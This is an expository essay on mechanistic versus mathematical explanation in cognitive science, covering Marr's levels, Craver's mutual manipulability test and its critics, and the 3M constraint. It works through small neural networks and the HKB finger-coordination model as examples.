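# Mechanistic and mathematical explanation in cognitive science, and what the debate implies for explaining neural networks

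## What it is to explain a capacity, and what a trained neural network is

Mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what each part does and how the parts fit together. Biologists explain how the heart pumps blood this way. Many philosophers of cognitive science think that mental capacities such as perception, memory, language and reasoning should be explained the same way. Others hold that some mathematical models explain a capacity without describing any parts. The dispute grew out of work on mechanisms in the life sciences in the 1990s and 2000s. It now extends to artificial neural networks, which are computer programs whose workings are hard to describe even though an engineer can read every number in them.

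The vision scientist David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, recounts an experiment that raises the problem in a simple form. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings of solid objects. They timed how long people took to judge whether the two objects differed only by a rotation or by a rotation and a reflection. The time rose in a straight line with the angle between the objects, so that

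T = a + bθ

where T is the time, θ the angle, and a and b are constants that the experimenter fits to the data. Suppose the fit were perfect, and the equation gave the right average time for any new pair of shapes. Would anyone then have explained how people compare shapes? Shepard and Metzler's result suggested that people turn one shape in the mind, little by little, until it matches the other. But the equation fits any process that takes longer in proportion to the angle, whether or not anything in the head resembles turning.

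### Describing, predicting and explaining

Describing a phenomenon (the behaviour or capacity that someone wants explained) only requires reporting it accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species' appearance correctly without explaining how the species came to look that way. Prediction is harder because it requires being right about cases that nobody has yet observed. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a falling barometer allows people to predict a storm and does not help explain it.

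The received view of the mid-twentieth century put explanation much closer to prediction. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave this view its standard form in 1948 with their deductive-nomological model, which many philosophers call the covering-law account. To explain an event, on this account, is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. One of Hempel's examples of a law is that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure. From this law and the premise that someone heated a particular gas under constant pressure, it follows that the gas expanded. By contrast, the generalisation that every member of a certain school board is bald may be true, but only by accident, so it cannot explain why any one member is bald. Hempel thought that a deduction from laws gives understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected. Scientists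 explain laws in the same way, by deducing them from deeper laws. Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), mentions the law of the simple pendulum, which follows from Newton's laws of motion.

The best-known counterexample to this account is a flagpole and its shadow. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a pole 10 metres high casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long. Because light travels in straight lines, one can deduce this length by dividing the pole's height by the tangent of the sun's angle. The deduction meets Hempel's conditions and seems to explain the shadow. But one can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, and that deduction meets the conditions just as well, although nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow. Wesley Salmon's diagnosis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that the pole causes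 the shadow and not the reverse. Defenders of the covering-law account could not easily use this diagnosis, because they analysed causation itself as lawlike regularity, and the regularity between pole and shadow holds in both directions. Some philosophers kept the requirement of deduction and looked for a further condition to add, while others built their theories around causes.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), report Cummins's observation that psychologists often use the word "effect" for what other sciences call a law. An example is the Garcia effect, the avoidance of a food after eating it led to nausea. Psychologists try to explain this effect rather than use it to explain other things. Bechtel and Abrahamsen find the same pattern in cell biology. In the last phase of respiration, the ratio of oxygen molecules that a cell consumes to molecules of ATP (the cell's store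 of energy) that it produces does not exceed 1 to 3. One may call this a law, but its explanation is that the process that forms ATP occurs three times in the sequence of chemical reactions that ends in water. Similarly, the straight line of mental rotation may help to explain why one person took longer over one pair of drawings than over another, without explaining why the line is straight.

### What would have happened otherwise

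Many in this debate, including the mechanist Carl Craver, draw on James Woodward's interventionism for their account of causation. An intervention is a change made to one variable alone, to see what depends on it; a randomised experiment is the standard case. On Woodward's view, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of E's values. Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow to about 13.9 metres, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't change the pole.

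Explanation, for Woodward, still involves deriving what happened from a generalisation and a set of conditions, but the generalisation must also give the value that E would have taken under other conditions. It thereby answers "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) works through the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire, which has the strength

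E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant of nature. A physicist derives this from Coulomb's law, which relates electric force to charge and distance, together with the shape of the wire and the spread of charge along it. Double the charge and the field doubles. The same law also yields the field that would have resulted if someone had bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a plane. Repainting the wire changes nothing, so its colour has no place in the explanation.

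Generalisations differ in what Woodward calls invariance, the range of changes under which they continue to hold. Hooke's law, by which a spring pulls back in proportion to its extension, fails if someone stretches the spring too far. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far wider range of masses and distances.

A person can also have an explanation without understanding it. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022) write in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* that virtually all philosophers agree that one can learn an accurate explanation by rote. On the most prominent view, the rote learner cannot use the explanation to work out what would have happened under different conditions.

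The equation for mental rotation has some explanatory value by Woodward's standard, because it gives the time people would have taken had the angle been larger. It cannot be used to predict what would happen if an injury disabled one of the brain areas involved. Interventionism does not by itself settle whether an explanation of the capacity must answer questions about such changes to the brain. It also does not rule out non-causal explanations.

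### Taking a system apart, and Marr's three levels

Researchers who want to know how a system works internally usually look for a mechanism, which consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce or constitute the phenomenon. In *Discovering complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) studied two strategies for finding mechanisms. Decomposition divides the system's activity into component operations, and localization assigns each operation to a part. For example, decomposition divides the heart's pumping into contracting, relaxing and blocking backward flow, and localization assigns the first two to the chambers and the third to the valves.

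Brains are harder to break down into parts and operations. Bechtel, in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* (2012), traces how neuroscientists did this for vision. In 1881 Hermann Munk placed basic visual processing in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, because animals with damage there had trouble seeing. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the area and found that they seemed only to pick out edges. Researchers then found areas further forward that responded to motion, colour, shape and the identity of objects. Munk had identified the right area for basic visual processing, but he had described what it does too broadly.

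Marr had shared the excitement over single-cell recording, but he came to think that the approach was missing something. Even if someone found a "grandmother cell", which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, he wrote, we would not know why the brain had one or how to construct one from the outputs of other cells. Marr concluded that we need to understand an information-processing machine at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

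An explanation at the level of **computational theory** states what the device does and why. The cash register adds, and addition is the appropriate operation because it matches what we expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr noted that these conditions define addition mathematically.

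The level of **representation and algorithm** concerns how the device computes the sum. For two items priced at 37 and 5 cents, a register that works in decimal adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes the 2, carries the 1 and reaches 42. A register that works in binary adds 100101 and 101 to get 101010, which is the same sum reached with different digits and carries.

The level of **hardware implementation** describes what physically carries out the steps, such as toothed wheels in an old cash register or transistors in a newer one. A child with a pencil may follow the same decimal algorithm as the register but share none of its hardware.

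Marr held that the three levels constrain one another only loosely, and that some phenomena need explaining at only one or two of them. For example, physical mechanism mostly explains the afterimage that people see after staring at a light bulb. The Necker cube is a flat drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Few people would accept an explanation of the flipping that described nerve cells but not the two three-dimensional shapes the drawing could represent.

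### Units, weights and training

Marr also remarked that someone who probes an ordinary computer and records from single elements is unlikely to discover what a given element is doing. The same difficulty arises with neural networks, even though their elements are very easy to probe.

A neural network is a large calculation that consists of many copies of a small one. Each copy is a **unit**. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a **weight**, adds the products together with a further constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. One common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest alone, so that a unit with inputs x₁ and x₂ yields

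max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

The resulting number is the unit's **activation** for that input. Engineers arrange units in **layers**. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each later layer takes the activations of an earlier one as its input, and the last layer gives the output, such as a score for how likely the photograph is to show a cat. The layers in between are called "hidden" only because they are neither input nor output.

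Engineers choose the number of units and how they connect, but the weights are normally set by training. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Calculus is then used to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. **Gradient descent** moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the procedure with more examples. In a large network, this means adjusting billions of weights over many thousands of steps.

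### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Call it network A:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Nine numbers specify the network completely, including the weights of 1 and the biases of zero. If each input is 0 or 1, there are four cases.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
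| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Gradient descent could have produced the weight of −2. Suppose this weight was −1.5 partway through training. The input (1, 1) would then give 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, but the desired output is 0. If the loss is the squared error, it is 0.25, and its gradient with respect to this weight is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. Subtracting one tenth of the gradient from the weight changes it to −1.6, which reduces the output to 0.4 and the loss to 0.16. Further steps on this example bring the weight closer to −2.

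The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. An electrician might recognise this as a staircase light with a switch at each end, and a programmer as the logical operation "exclusive or". If the inputs are two people's votes, the network detects disagreement. The weights are the same in all three cases, so we cannot determine from them which of these jobs the network has, which was Marr's question of what a device computes and why.

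The four cases leave the method open as well. Network B has different weights:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Network B gives the same four outputs as network A, but it uses the difference between the inputs rather than their sum. When both inputs are 0.5, A gives 1 and B gives 0. Holding h₂ at zero makes A wrong only on (1, 1), where it gives 2, and B wrong only on (0, 1), where it gives 0.

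A patient reader can work all this out from the weights when there are only nine numbers, but nobody can when there are billions, even though they are just as visible. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), observes that we have access to every parameter and activation of such a network and know exactly which mathematical function it implements. She argues that if we still feel there is more to know, we must have a goal beyond knowing the function.

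That goal depends in part on **what makes a detail relevant**. If we double the weights and bias that lead into h₂ in network A and halve the weight that leads out of it, the output stays the same for every possible input, so the exact size of those numbers makes no difference to what the network computes. But it matters that h₂ stays at zero until the inputs add up to more than 1. Nobody can sort the details of a brain or a large network by inspection in this way, and philosophers disagree about the rule for sorting them.

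They also disagree about **whether a model can explain without mapping onto parts**. The statement "The output is 1 when the inputs differ" is correct in all four cases for both A and B, and it mentions no hidden unit. Some philosophers would count such a statement, suitably developed, as an explanation of what the two networks have in common. Others would consider it a compact description of the behaviour that still needs explaining.

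## The mechanistic account of which parts are relevant

A brain contains blood vessels and supporting tissue as well as nerve cells, and not every nerve cell takes part in every task. Someone explaining how people remember a word must therefore choose which parts to include. Carl Craver made this choice central to the philosophy of neuroscience in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). He held that a good explanation of a capacity describes all and only the parts relevant to it. A part has **constitutive relevance** to a phenomenon when its activity helps make up that phenomenon, and Craver calls such a part a component of the mechanism.

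### Mechanisms and their levels

Most philosophers start from the definition in Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), which describes mechanisms as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a finishing one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that mechanists have mostly tried to describe how scientists use the word rather than give strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

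A common example is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of the connection between two nerve cells, which neuroscientists study as a mechanism of learning and memory. Povich describes one form of it in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*. The sending cell releases glutamate, which binds to NMDA receptors on the receiving cell and opens a channel in each. But a magnesium ion plugs each channel while the receiving cell is inactive. Frequent signals through another kind of receptor, the AMPA receptor, activate the cell, which dislodges the magnesium. Calcium then flows in and starts a long series of reactions that eventually adds AMPA receptors and strengthens the connection.

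The arrangement of the parts matters here as much as the parts themselves. Because of the magnesium plug, calcium enters only when glutamate reaches a cell that is already active. Mechanists call a heap of sand an aggregate, because its weight is the sum of the weights of its grains, however they are arranged. A mechanism need not resemble a machine, though. Hochstein reports in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that today's mechanists allow components that lack clear boundaries or are spread out over the system.

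A mechanism is always a mechanism for something. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, point out that there are mechanisms for the things a worm does, but no mechanism of the worm itself. Their example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when touched on the head. The components of the mechanism for this response include nerve cells and muscles, and the nerve cells have their own components, such as channels that let charged particles through.

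Mechanists define levels by this nesting. One thing is at a lower level than another if and only if it is a component in the other's mechanism. These levels exist only within a particular mechanism, so it makes no sense to ask whether a worm's muscle is at the same level as a bicycle's chain. They also differ from Marr's three levels, which are not related as part to whole. For example, a cash register's wheels are not parts of the addition it performs.

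Craver and his co-authors hold that nothing at one level of a mechanism causes anything at another, because a cause must be distinct from its effect. For example, a nerve cell signals with a brief electrical pulse, the action potential, which has a rising phase and a falling phase. The rising phase causes the falling phase, but it doesn't cause the action potential as a whole, because it is part of the action potential and would have to cause itself.

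### Components, causes, correlates and background conditions

Some factors relevant to a phenomenon are causes of it but not components. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts two questions about memory for past events. One is how children come to have it, and the answer may cite the growth of certain brain areas and the way parents and children interact. The other is how people store such memories, and the answer describes the parts now at work and what each does. A conversation at age three may have helped produce the capacity, but it isn't one of its working parts.

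Other things merely accompany the phenomenon. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform a mental task, and brain scanners rely on this. Craver argued in 2007 that the rise is not part of the mechanism for the task, because people could still do the task if someone prevented the rise.

Craver counted the heart, by contrast, as a background condition. People need a beating heart for word-stem completion, a common memory test in which they see the first few letters of a word and supply the rest, but they need it just as much to do sums or recognise a face.

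### The test of mutual manipulability

Craver's test for telling components from the rest is **mutual manipulability**. He writes S for the whole system and ψ for its behaviour, X for a part and φ for what that part does. X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if three conditions hold:

- X is a part of S.
- Some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
- Some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

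Both changes must occur under the conditions that the explanation is meant to cover, and both must result from interventions in Woodward's sense. A part is irrelevant if neither change is possible.

Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, say the test is popular partly because it seems to make good sense of how life scientists experiment. In the worm, for example, one of the cells that respond to a touch on the head is a sensory neuron called ALML. Its signals pass through a network of other neurons to the motor neurons and muscles that drive the worm backwards. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether ALML's firing is a component of the mechanism for backing up.

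In an **interference** experiment, the biologist removes or silences ALML, touches the worm's head and watches whether it still backs up. Holding h₂ at zero in network A was an interference experiment. In a **stimulation** experiment, the biologist passes a current into ALML to make it fire, without touching the head, and watches whether the worm backs up. Both experiments work from the bottom up, by changing the part and observing the whole. An **activation** experiment works from the top down. The biologist touches the head so that the worm does the whole task, and records from ALML during the task.

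The results are most informative together. By interference alone, the heart would count as a component of memory, since stopping it stops the remembering. But it fails the other tests, because making it beat does not complete any words and completing words is not what makes it beat. By activation alone, blood flow would count as one too, but it fails the interference test.

Read literally, though, Craver's conditions make a part irrelevant to a phenomenon only if manipulating either one fails to change the other. Stopping the heart changes the remembering, and doing the task changes the blood flow, so the conditions leave both cases undecided. Craver and colleagues confirm this reading. In 2007, however, Craver had excluded blood flow on the failure of interference alone. Whether that failure is enough to exclude a part became important once critics had forced a revision of the test.

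### The fat-handedness objection

The problem is the condition that some change to the whole must change the part. *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) argues that the kind of intervention this requires could not exist.

An intervention in Woodward's sense changes one variable and can affect a second only through the first. Lowering the air pressure in a region would move a barometer's needle and also bring on a storm, but it would not show that the needle causes storms, because the pressure affects the storm without going through the needle. An intervention that affects its target along two or more separate routes is called **fat-handed**.

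Baumgartner and Gebharter apply this to the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when someone touches them. The folding happens because potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in those cells drops, and their tissue collapses. Is the release of potassium a component of the folding? According to mutual manipulability, there must be an intervention on the folding that changes the release. The argument that there cannot be one goes as follows:

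1. The folding cannot change unless something changes among the parts that make it up. (Philosophers say that the folding *supervenes* on the parts.)
2. So anything that causes a change in the folding, such as a touch, also causes a change in at least one part.
3. The folding and its parts do not cause one another, because a whole and its parts are not distinct.
4. So the touch cannot affect the part by way of the folding, nor the folding by way of the part. It must affect them along separate routes.
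5. A cause that reaches the part by a route that bypasses the folding is not an intervention on the folding with respect to that part.

None of these steps depends on the mimosa or the touch, so the condition fails for every part of every mechanism. If mutual manipulability is necessary for constitutive relevance, then no mechanism has any components. If it is only sufficient, mechanisms can still have components, but we can never use mutual manipulability to identify them.

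In the other direction, a clean intervention on a part is still possible, because one can alter some potassium ions without altering the folding.

A mechanist could resist the argument by rejecting the third step. Bert Leuridan has argued that on Woodward's theory constitutive relevance is a kind of causation, which runs both ways between part and whole. Few mechanists have accepted this, because it implies that overlapping things instantaneously cause each other. Woodward later relaxed his definition of an intervention, so that an intervention on a whole may also act directly on the parts that the whole supervenes on. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that under the relaxed definition the folding still counts as a cause of the potassium release. Requiring that a cause be able to change before its effect does would avoid this result. But if a touch always acts on the leaf and the potassium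 separately, the touch is enough to explain why the two change together, and the experiment gives no reason to think that one is a component of the other.

### Relevance as lying between input and output

Craver and colleagues accept that nobody can intervene cleanly on a whole with respect to its parts, but they deny that an activation experiment involves such an intervention. The biologist's touch on the worm's head acts on the input to the process, which they write as ψ_in. The worm's backward movement is the output, ψ_out. The behaviour ψ is the whole process from input to output, and ALML's firing is a stage within it. An activation experiment tests whether the input causes the firing on occasions when the output follows. An interference experiment tests whether the input can still bring about the output without the firing, and a stimulation experiment tests whether the firing can bring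 about the output. These are ordinary causal questions about events at different times, so the argument about wholes and parts does not apply to them.

They add a further requirement, which they call matching. The activity in the bottom-up experiments must be of the same kind as the activity in the top-down experiment, and in an overlapping range. Suppose a touch makes some neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and the experimenter then drives the same neuron with a steady 80 pulses a second and sees the worm turn. One could describe the neuron as "activated" in both experiments, but the kind of activity was different. The range can also fail to match. Brushing the worm's head with a hair raises ALML's firing rate, and an extreme firing rate can kill the cell, but no amount of brushing will kill it.

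They conclude that a part is constitutively relevant if it passes all these tests. It is relevant because of **causal betweenness**, meaning that its activity lies causally between the input and the output. They present the tests as sufficient but not necessary for relevance. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may change nothing even though both normally contribute. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that turns with the pedals. Without it, pedalling does not move the bicycle, but one cannot drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling does not change the bracket. They still count it as a component.

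In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, the newest detailed assessment of this reply, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue that it gives up both aims of the original account. The first aim was to distinguish constitutive relevance from causation, but the reply makes constitutive relevance a position on a causal path, so finding components becomes the familiar problem of finding intermediate causes. The second aim was to separate components from non-components, but merely sufficient tests can never show that something is *not* a component. This matters in the debate over whether the mind extends beyond the head. Some philosophers have used the new tests to argue that devices outside the body are parts of a cognitive process, but no result of these tests could count against such a claim.

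Losing a special non-causal relation seems acceptable, at least for scientists, because the biologist still performs the same three experiments and has a clearer account of what they show. The inability to exclude parts is more serious, but it is a limitation of the tests, not of the idea of betweenness. If the rise in blood flow has no effect on how people perform a task, it is not on a causal path to the performance, so it is not a component. Baumgartner and Casini themselves note that standard methods of causal inference can test for such paths.

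They also find a case that passes all the tests but shouldn't. Their example is abstract, but we can illustrate it with a worm that has two neurons, P and Q. Q fires whenever someone touches the worm's head. P's behavior depends on the worm's state.

| State of the worm | When P fires | What makes the worm back up | Experiment on P that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | P and Q firing together | interference |
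| 2 | only if the experimenter stimulates it | P firing | stimulation |
| 3 | when someone touches the head | Q firing | activation |

An experimenter who ran each experiment with the worm in a different state would wrongly conclude that P lies between the touch and the movement, when the touch does not have its effect through P in any state. Holding the worm's state fixed prevents this error in this example, because P does not pass all three tests in any single state. Craver's original conditions specified the circumstances that the request for explanation is about, and the revised conditions would need a similar clause.

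Standing conditions such as the bracket are harder to deal with. Pedalling does not affect the bracket, so it is unclear in what sense the bracket lies *causally* between pedalling and moving. If anything that must be in place for the process to work counts as a component, then so do gravity and the friction of the road. One could admit only standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle, but Craver and colleagues dropped the requirement of parthood and took pride in doing so. Restoring it would not be enough anyway. The heart is part of the person just as the bracket is part of the bicycle, so the same rule would also make the heart a candidate for the mechanism of memory.

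Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory that uses the fat-handedness behind the objection to define constitution. On their No De-Coupling theory, a phenomenon's components are a set of its parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one part in the set, however many further causes researchers discover. The set must also contain no part that could be removed with this condition still holding. If someone found a way to fold a mimosa's leaf without affecting any part in a proposed set, the set would be wrong. The theory keeps constitution distinct from causation, and it counts both kidneys as components but not the bracket. Its practical weakness is that no experiment or series of experiments can establish that no cause leaves the whole set unchanged, so researchers can only search for such a cause and grow more confident as they fail to find one.

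### Which causes, which parts and which level?

A mechanist with a sound test of relevance would still have to decide how to divide the system into parts to test. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have never said how, and that their account so far amounts to little more than the slogan that some explanations show how things work.

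She starts from a textbook explanation of why a nerve cell releases neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries signals between such cells, when it receives some. The chemical binds to receptors at one end of the cell and opens channels. Sodium rushes in, further channels open one after another along the cell, calcium enters at the far end, and small sacs there release their own neurotransmitter. Franklin-Hall then constructs three rival explanations that also describe organised parts and also lead from the input to the output:

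- One cites the slight vibration of the cell's membrane that accompanies the binding, although the vibration has no effect on what follows.
- One divides the cell into four large chunks from end to end, each of which changes the state of the next.
- One describes the movements of all the cell's atoms.

All three seem worse than the textbook explanation, and Franklin-Hall asks which mechanist principle rules them out. Mechanists say that an explanation must cite causes. Some define causes as activities, but decline to say what activities have in common except that competent scientists recognise them. Others borrow Woodward's theory, which she considers "perfectly reasonable", but she adds that they then contribute nothing of their own on this point.

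Mechanists also say that an explanation must cite real components and not arbitrary pieces. Craver has proposed that a component should have stable properties, exist under normal conditions, and be something we can detect in several independent ways and use to change other things. Quarter-neurons meet all these requirements. They also pass the test of mutual manipulability, because damaging any quarter can stop the release, and exposing the cell to neurotransmitter changes every quarter. The newer theories do not obviously exclude the quarters either, since each quarter lies causally between the input and the output, and every cause of the release acts on at least one of the four.

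Finally, mechanists recommend explaining a phenomenon by the components one level below it. But they define levels in terms of components, so this advice doesn't help until someone specifies what counts as a component. Franklin-Hall also asks why an explanation should stop one level down. If describing a phenomenon's components improves the explanation, describing the components of those components should improve it further, and so on down to atoms.

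Mechanists' best answer relies on Woodward's idea that an explanation shows what would have happened under other conditions. This easily handles the vibrating membrane. If someone held the membrane still, the cell would release its neurotransmitter as before, so the vibration is irrelevant. Mechanists took the idea from Woodward, which affects who deserves credit for it but not whether it works.

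The same idea lets mechanists admit that quarter-neurons are genuine components and still hold that the explanation citing them is poor. Povich measures a model's explanatory power by how many relevant "what if things had been different?" questions we can answer with it, and how much control it gives us. We can use the textbook account to work out what a drug would do if it blocked the sodium channels but not the calcium channels. We cannot do this with the account in terms of quarters, because it never mentions channels.

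The atomic description would be the best by this measure alone, but mechanists never asked for every detail. Hochstein reports that Kaplan and Craver, replying to critics in 2020, said that only *relevant* details improve an explanation. Most changes to single atoms don't affect whether the cell releases anything. The others affect it through something like the opening of a channel, so once we know which channels opened, details about the atoms add no information about the release. Franklin-Hall calls this appeal to difference-making the mechanists' most promising reply on where to stop adding detail, although she argues against it elsewhere.

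Someone could equally argue that once we know the state of the last quarter of the cell, the channels tell us nothing more about the release. The channels are the better choice because we want to answer questions about drugs as well as about whether the signal arrives. A surgeon who wanted to know where along the cell a cut would block the signal might do better with the quarters. So mechanists who answer Franklin-Hall in this way have to accept that the right parts depend on which questions an explanation is meant to answer, as well as on how the system is built.

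## Kaplan and Craver's case against abstract models

Many models in cognitive science are equations that mention no parts, so they cannot be judged on whether they identify the right ones. Craver argued in 2006 that such a model may fit the data perfectly and still explain nothing. In 2011 he and David Kaplan, another philosopher of neuroscience, turned this into a general requirement for explanatory models. Their main opponents include **dynamicists**, who explain behaviour with equations for how a few quantities change over time.

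### Phenomenal models and mechanistic ones

A **phenomenal model** describes or predicts a phenomenon without specifying what produces it. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), uses Ptolemy's astronomy as an example. Ptolemy had each planet travel around a small circle whose centre travels around a larger one. Astronomers could work out from these circles where a planet would appear in the night sky, but the circles are not why planets move as they do. Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen gives off is equally useful and equally unexplanatory:

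λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

Setting n to 3 gives about 6,562 ångströms, the wavelength of the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. Larger whole numbers give the other lines in the series. The formula does not show why hydrogen emits light at these wavelengths.

A mechanistic model specifies the mechanism behind a phenomenon. Most such models have gaps, and Craver calls a model with gaps a mechanism sketch. He warns that words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" often hide such gaps. The model must also describe the parts that actually produce the phenomenon. Someone can multiply two numbers by sliding two sticks marked with logarithmic scales past each other, but a description of the sticks shows only one way multiplication could happen. It doesn't explain how most people multiply.

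### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

Craver's main test case is the model of the action potential that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is some 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an action potential the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts, drops below its resting value and then recovers. Hodgkin and Huxley studied this in the giant axon of the squid, an unusually thick nerve fibre, and wrote the current across its membrane as

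I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

Here V is the voltage and C the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are the currents of potassium, sodium and all remaining ions. Each current equals a conductance, which measures how easily the ions cross the membrane, times the difference between V and the voltage at which that ion's net flow would stop. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. With m at 0.9 and h at 0.5, for example, the sodium conductance is 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 36 per cent of its maximum. From these equations Hodgkin and Huxley derived the size, shape, speed and threshold of the action potential, and they won a Nobel Prize for the work.

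They nevertheless denied that they had explained how the membrane changes its conductance. They had pictured four particles in the membrane. Three must all move before sodium can pass, and the fourth can block it. On this picture, m³h is the probability that all three have moved and the fourth is not blocking sodium. But they wrote that very different equations would probably have fitted the data equally well, and that the good fit was no evidence for the particles. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk, whom Craver quotes, later said that they could have used lookup tables instead of equations.

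For years afterwards, biophysicists distrusted claims about the mechanism behind the action potential. At Biophysical Society meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Bertil Hille and others then showed that the channels are proteins that change shape to let particular ions through. In Craver's view, only these discoveries turned a model of the action potential into an explanation.

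The Hodgkin-Huxley model is a less clear-cut case than Ptolemy's. Sodium, potassium and the membrane all exist, and Craver allows that the equations, together with what physiologists already knew about them, gave a partial explanation. The phenomenal part is the equations for n, m and h, but he concedes in a footnote that some aspects of even these later turned out to match features of the channels, though imperfectly and by luck. If so, part of the match between model and mechanism existed in 1952, and Hodgkin and Huxley lacked evidence for it. The history bears mainly on whether anyone had reason to think the model was explanatory, which is a separate question from whether it was.

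### The 3M constraint

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned the distinction into a rule, the model-to-mechanism-mapping or **3M constraint**. A successful explanatory model in cognitive and systems neuroscience has to meet two conditions:

- (a) Its variables correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon.
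- (b) The dependencies it posits among these variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components, which may be quantifiable.

Condition (b) is needed because an equation does not by itself distinguish causes from effects. The formula for a pendulum's period can be rearranged to give its length, as Craver notes, but the length is a cause of the period, not the other way around.

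The constraint's wording doesn't specify how many variables and dependencies must correspond to something in the mechanism. Kaplan has given it a weak reading, which requires only that at least one variable map onto a feature of the mechanism and at least one dependency map onto a causal relation in it. On this reading, a model can leave out a great deal and still explain, though Kaplan also claims that adding relevant detail would improve it.

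### Two fingers and one equation

The most disputed example is a model of how people move two fingers at once. People who wag both index fingers from side to side at the same slow pace can easily keep up either of two patterns. In the in-phase pattern, the fingers point inward together and then outward together. In the antiphase pattern, they move in parallel, like most windscreen wipers. The psychologist Scott Kelso found that people who start in antiphase and gradually speed up switch abruptly to the in-phase pattern. People who start in phase do not switch, and slowing down again doesn't bring the antiphase pattern back.

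Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz captured all this in 1985 in a single equation, now called the HKB model:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The variable φ is the relative phase of the two fingers, which is 0 when they are in phase and π (180 degrees) when they are in antiphase. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. The right-hand side is zero at both φ = 0 and φ = π, so the fingers will keep either pattern if nothing disturbs them. A pattern is stable only if small disturbances die away.

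To test antiphase, write φ = π + ε, where ε is a small deviation. Then sin φ is approximately −ε and sin 2φ is approximately 2ε, so that

dε/dt ≈ (a − 4b)ε

The deviation shrinks if a − 4b is negative and grows if it is positive, so antiphase movement is stable only while b/a is greater than 1/4. The same calculation around φ = 0 gives −(a + 4b)ε, so the in-phase pattern is stable at every speed when a and b are positive. Setting a to 1 gives the following values.

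| b/a | a − 4b | What happens to a small deviation from antiphase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.00 | falls to 37% of its size in 1 unit of time |
| 0.30 | −0.20 | takes 5 units |
| 0.26 | −0.04 | takes 25 units |
| 0.20 | +0.20 | grows until the fingers are in phase |

Suppose the relative phase of a person's fingers is 170 degrees, 10 degrees off antiphase. With b/a at 0.5, dφ/dt is about +0.17 and the phase returns to 180 degrees. With b/a at 0.2, dφ/dt is about −0.04 and the phase drifts to 0. Raising b/a again then makes antiphase stable but does not move the fingers back to it.

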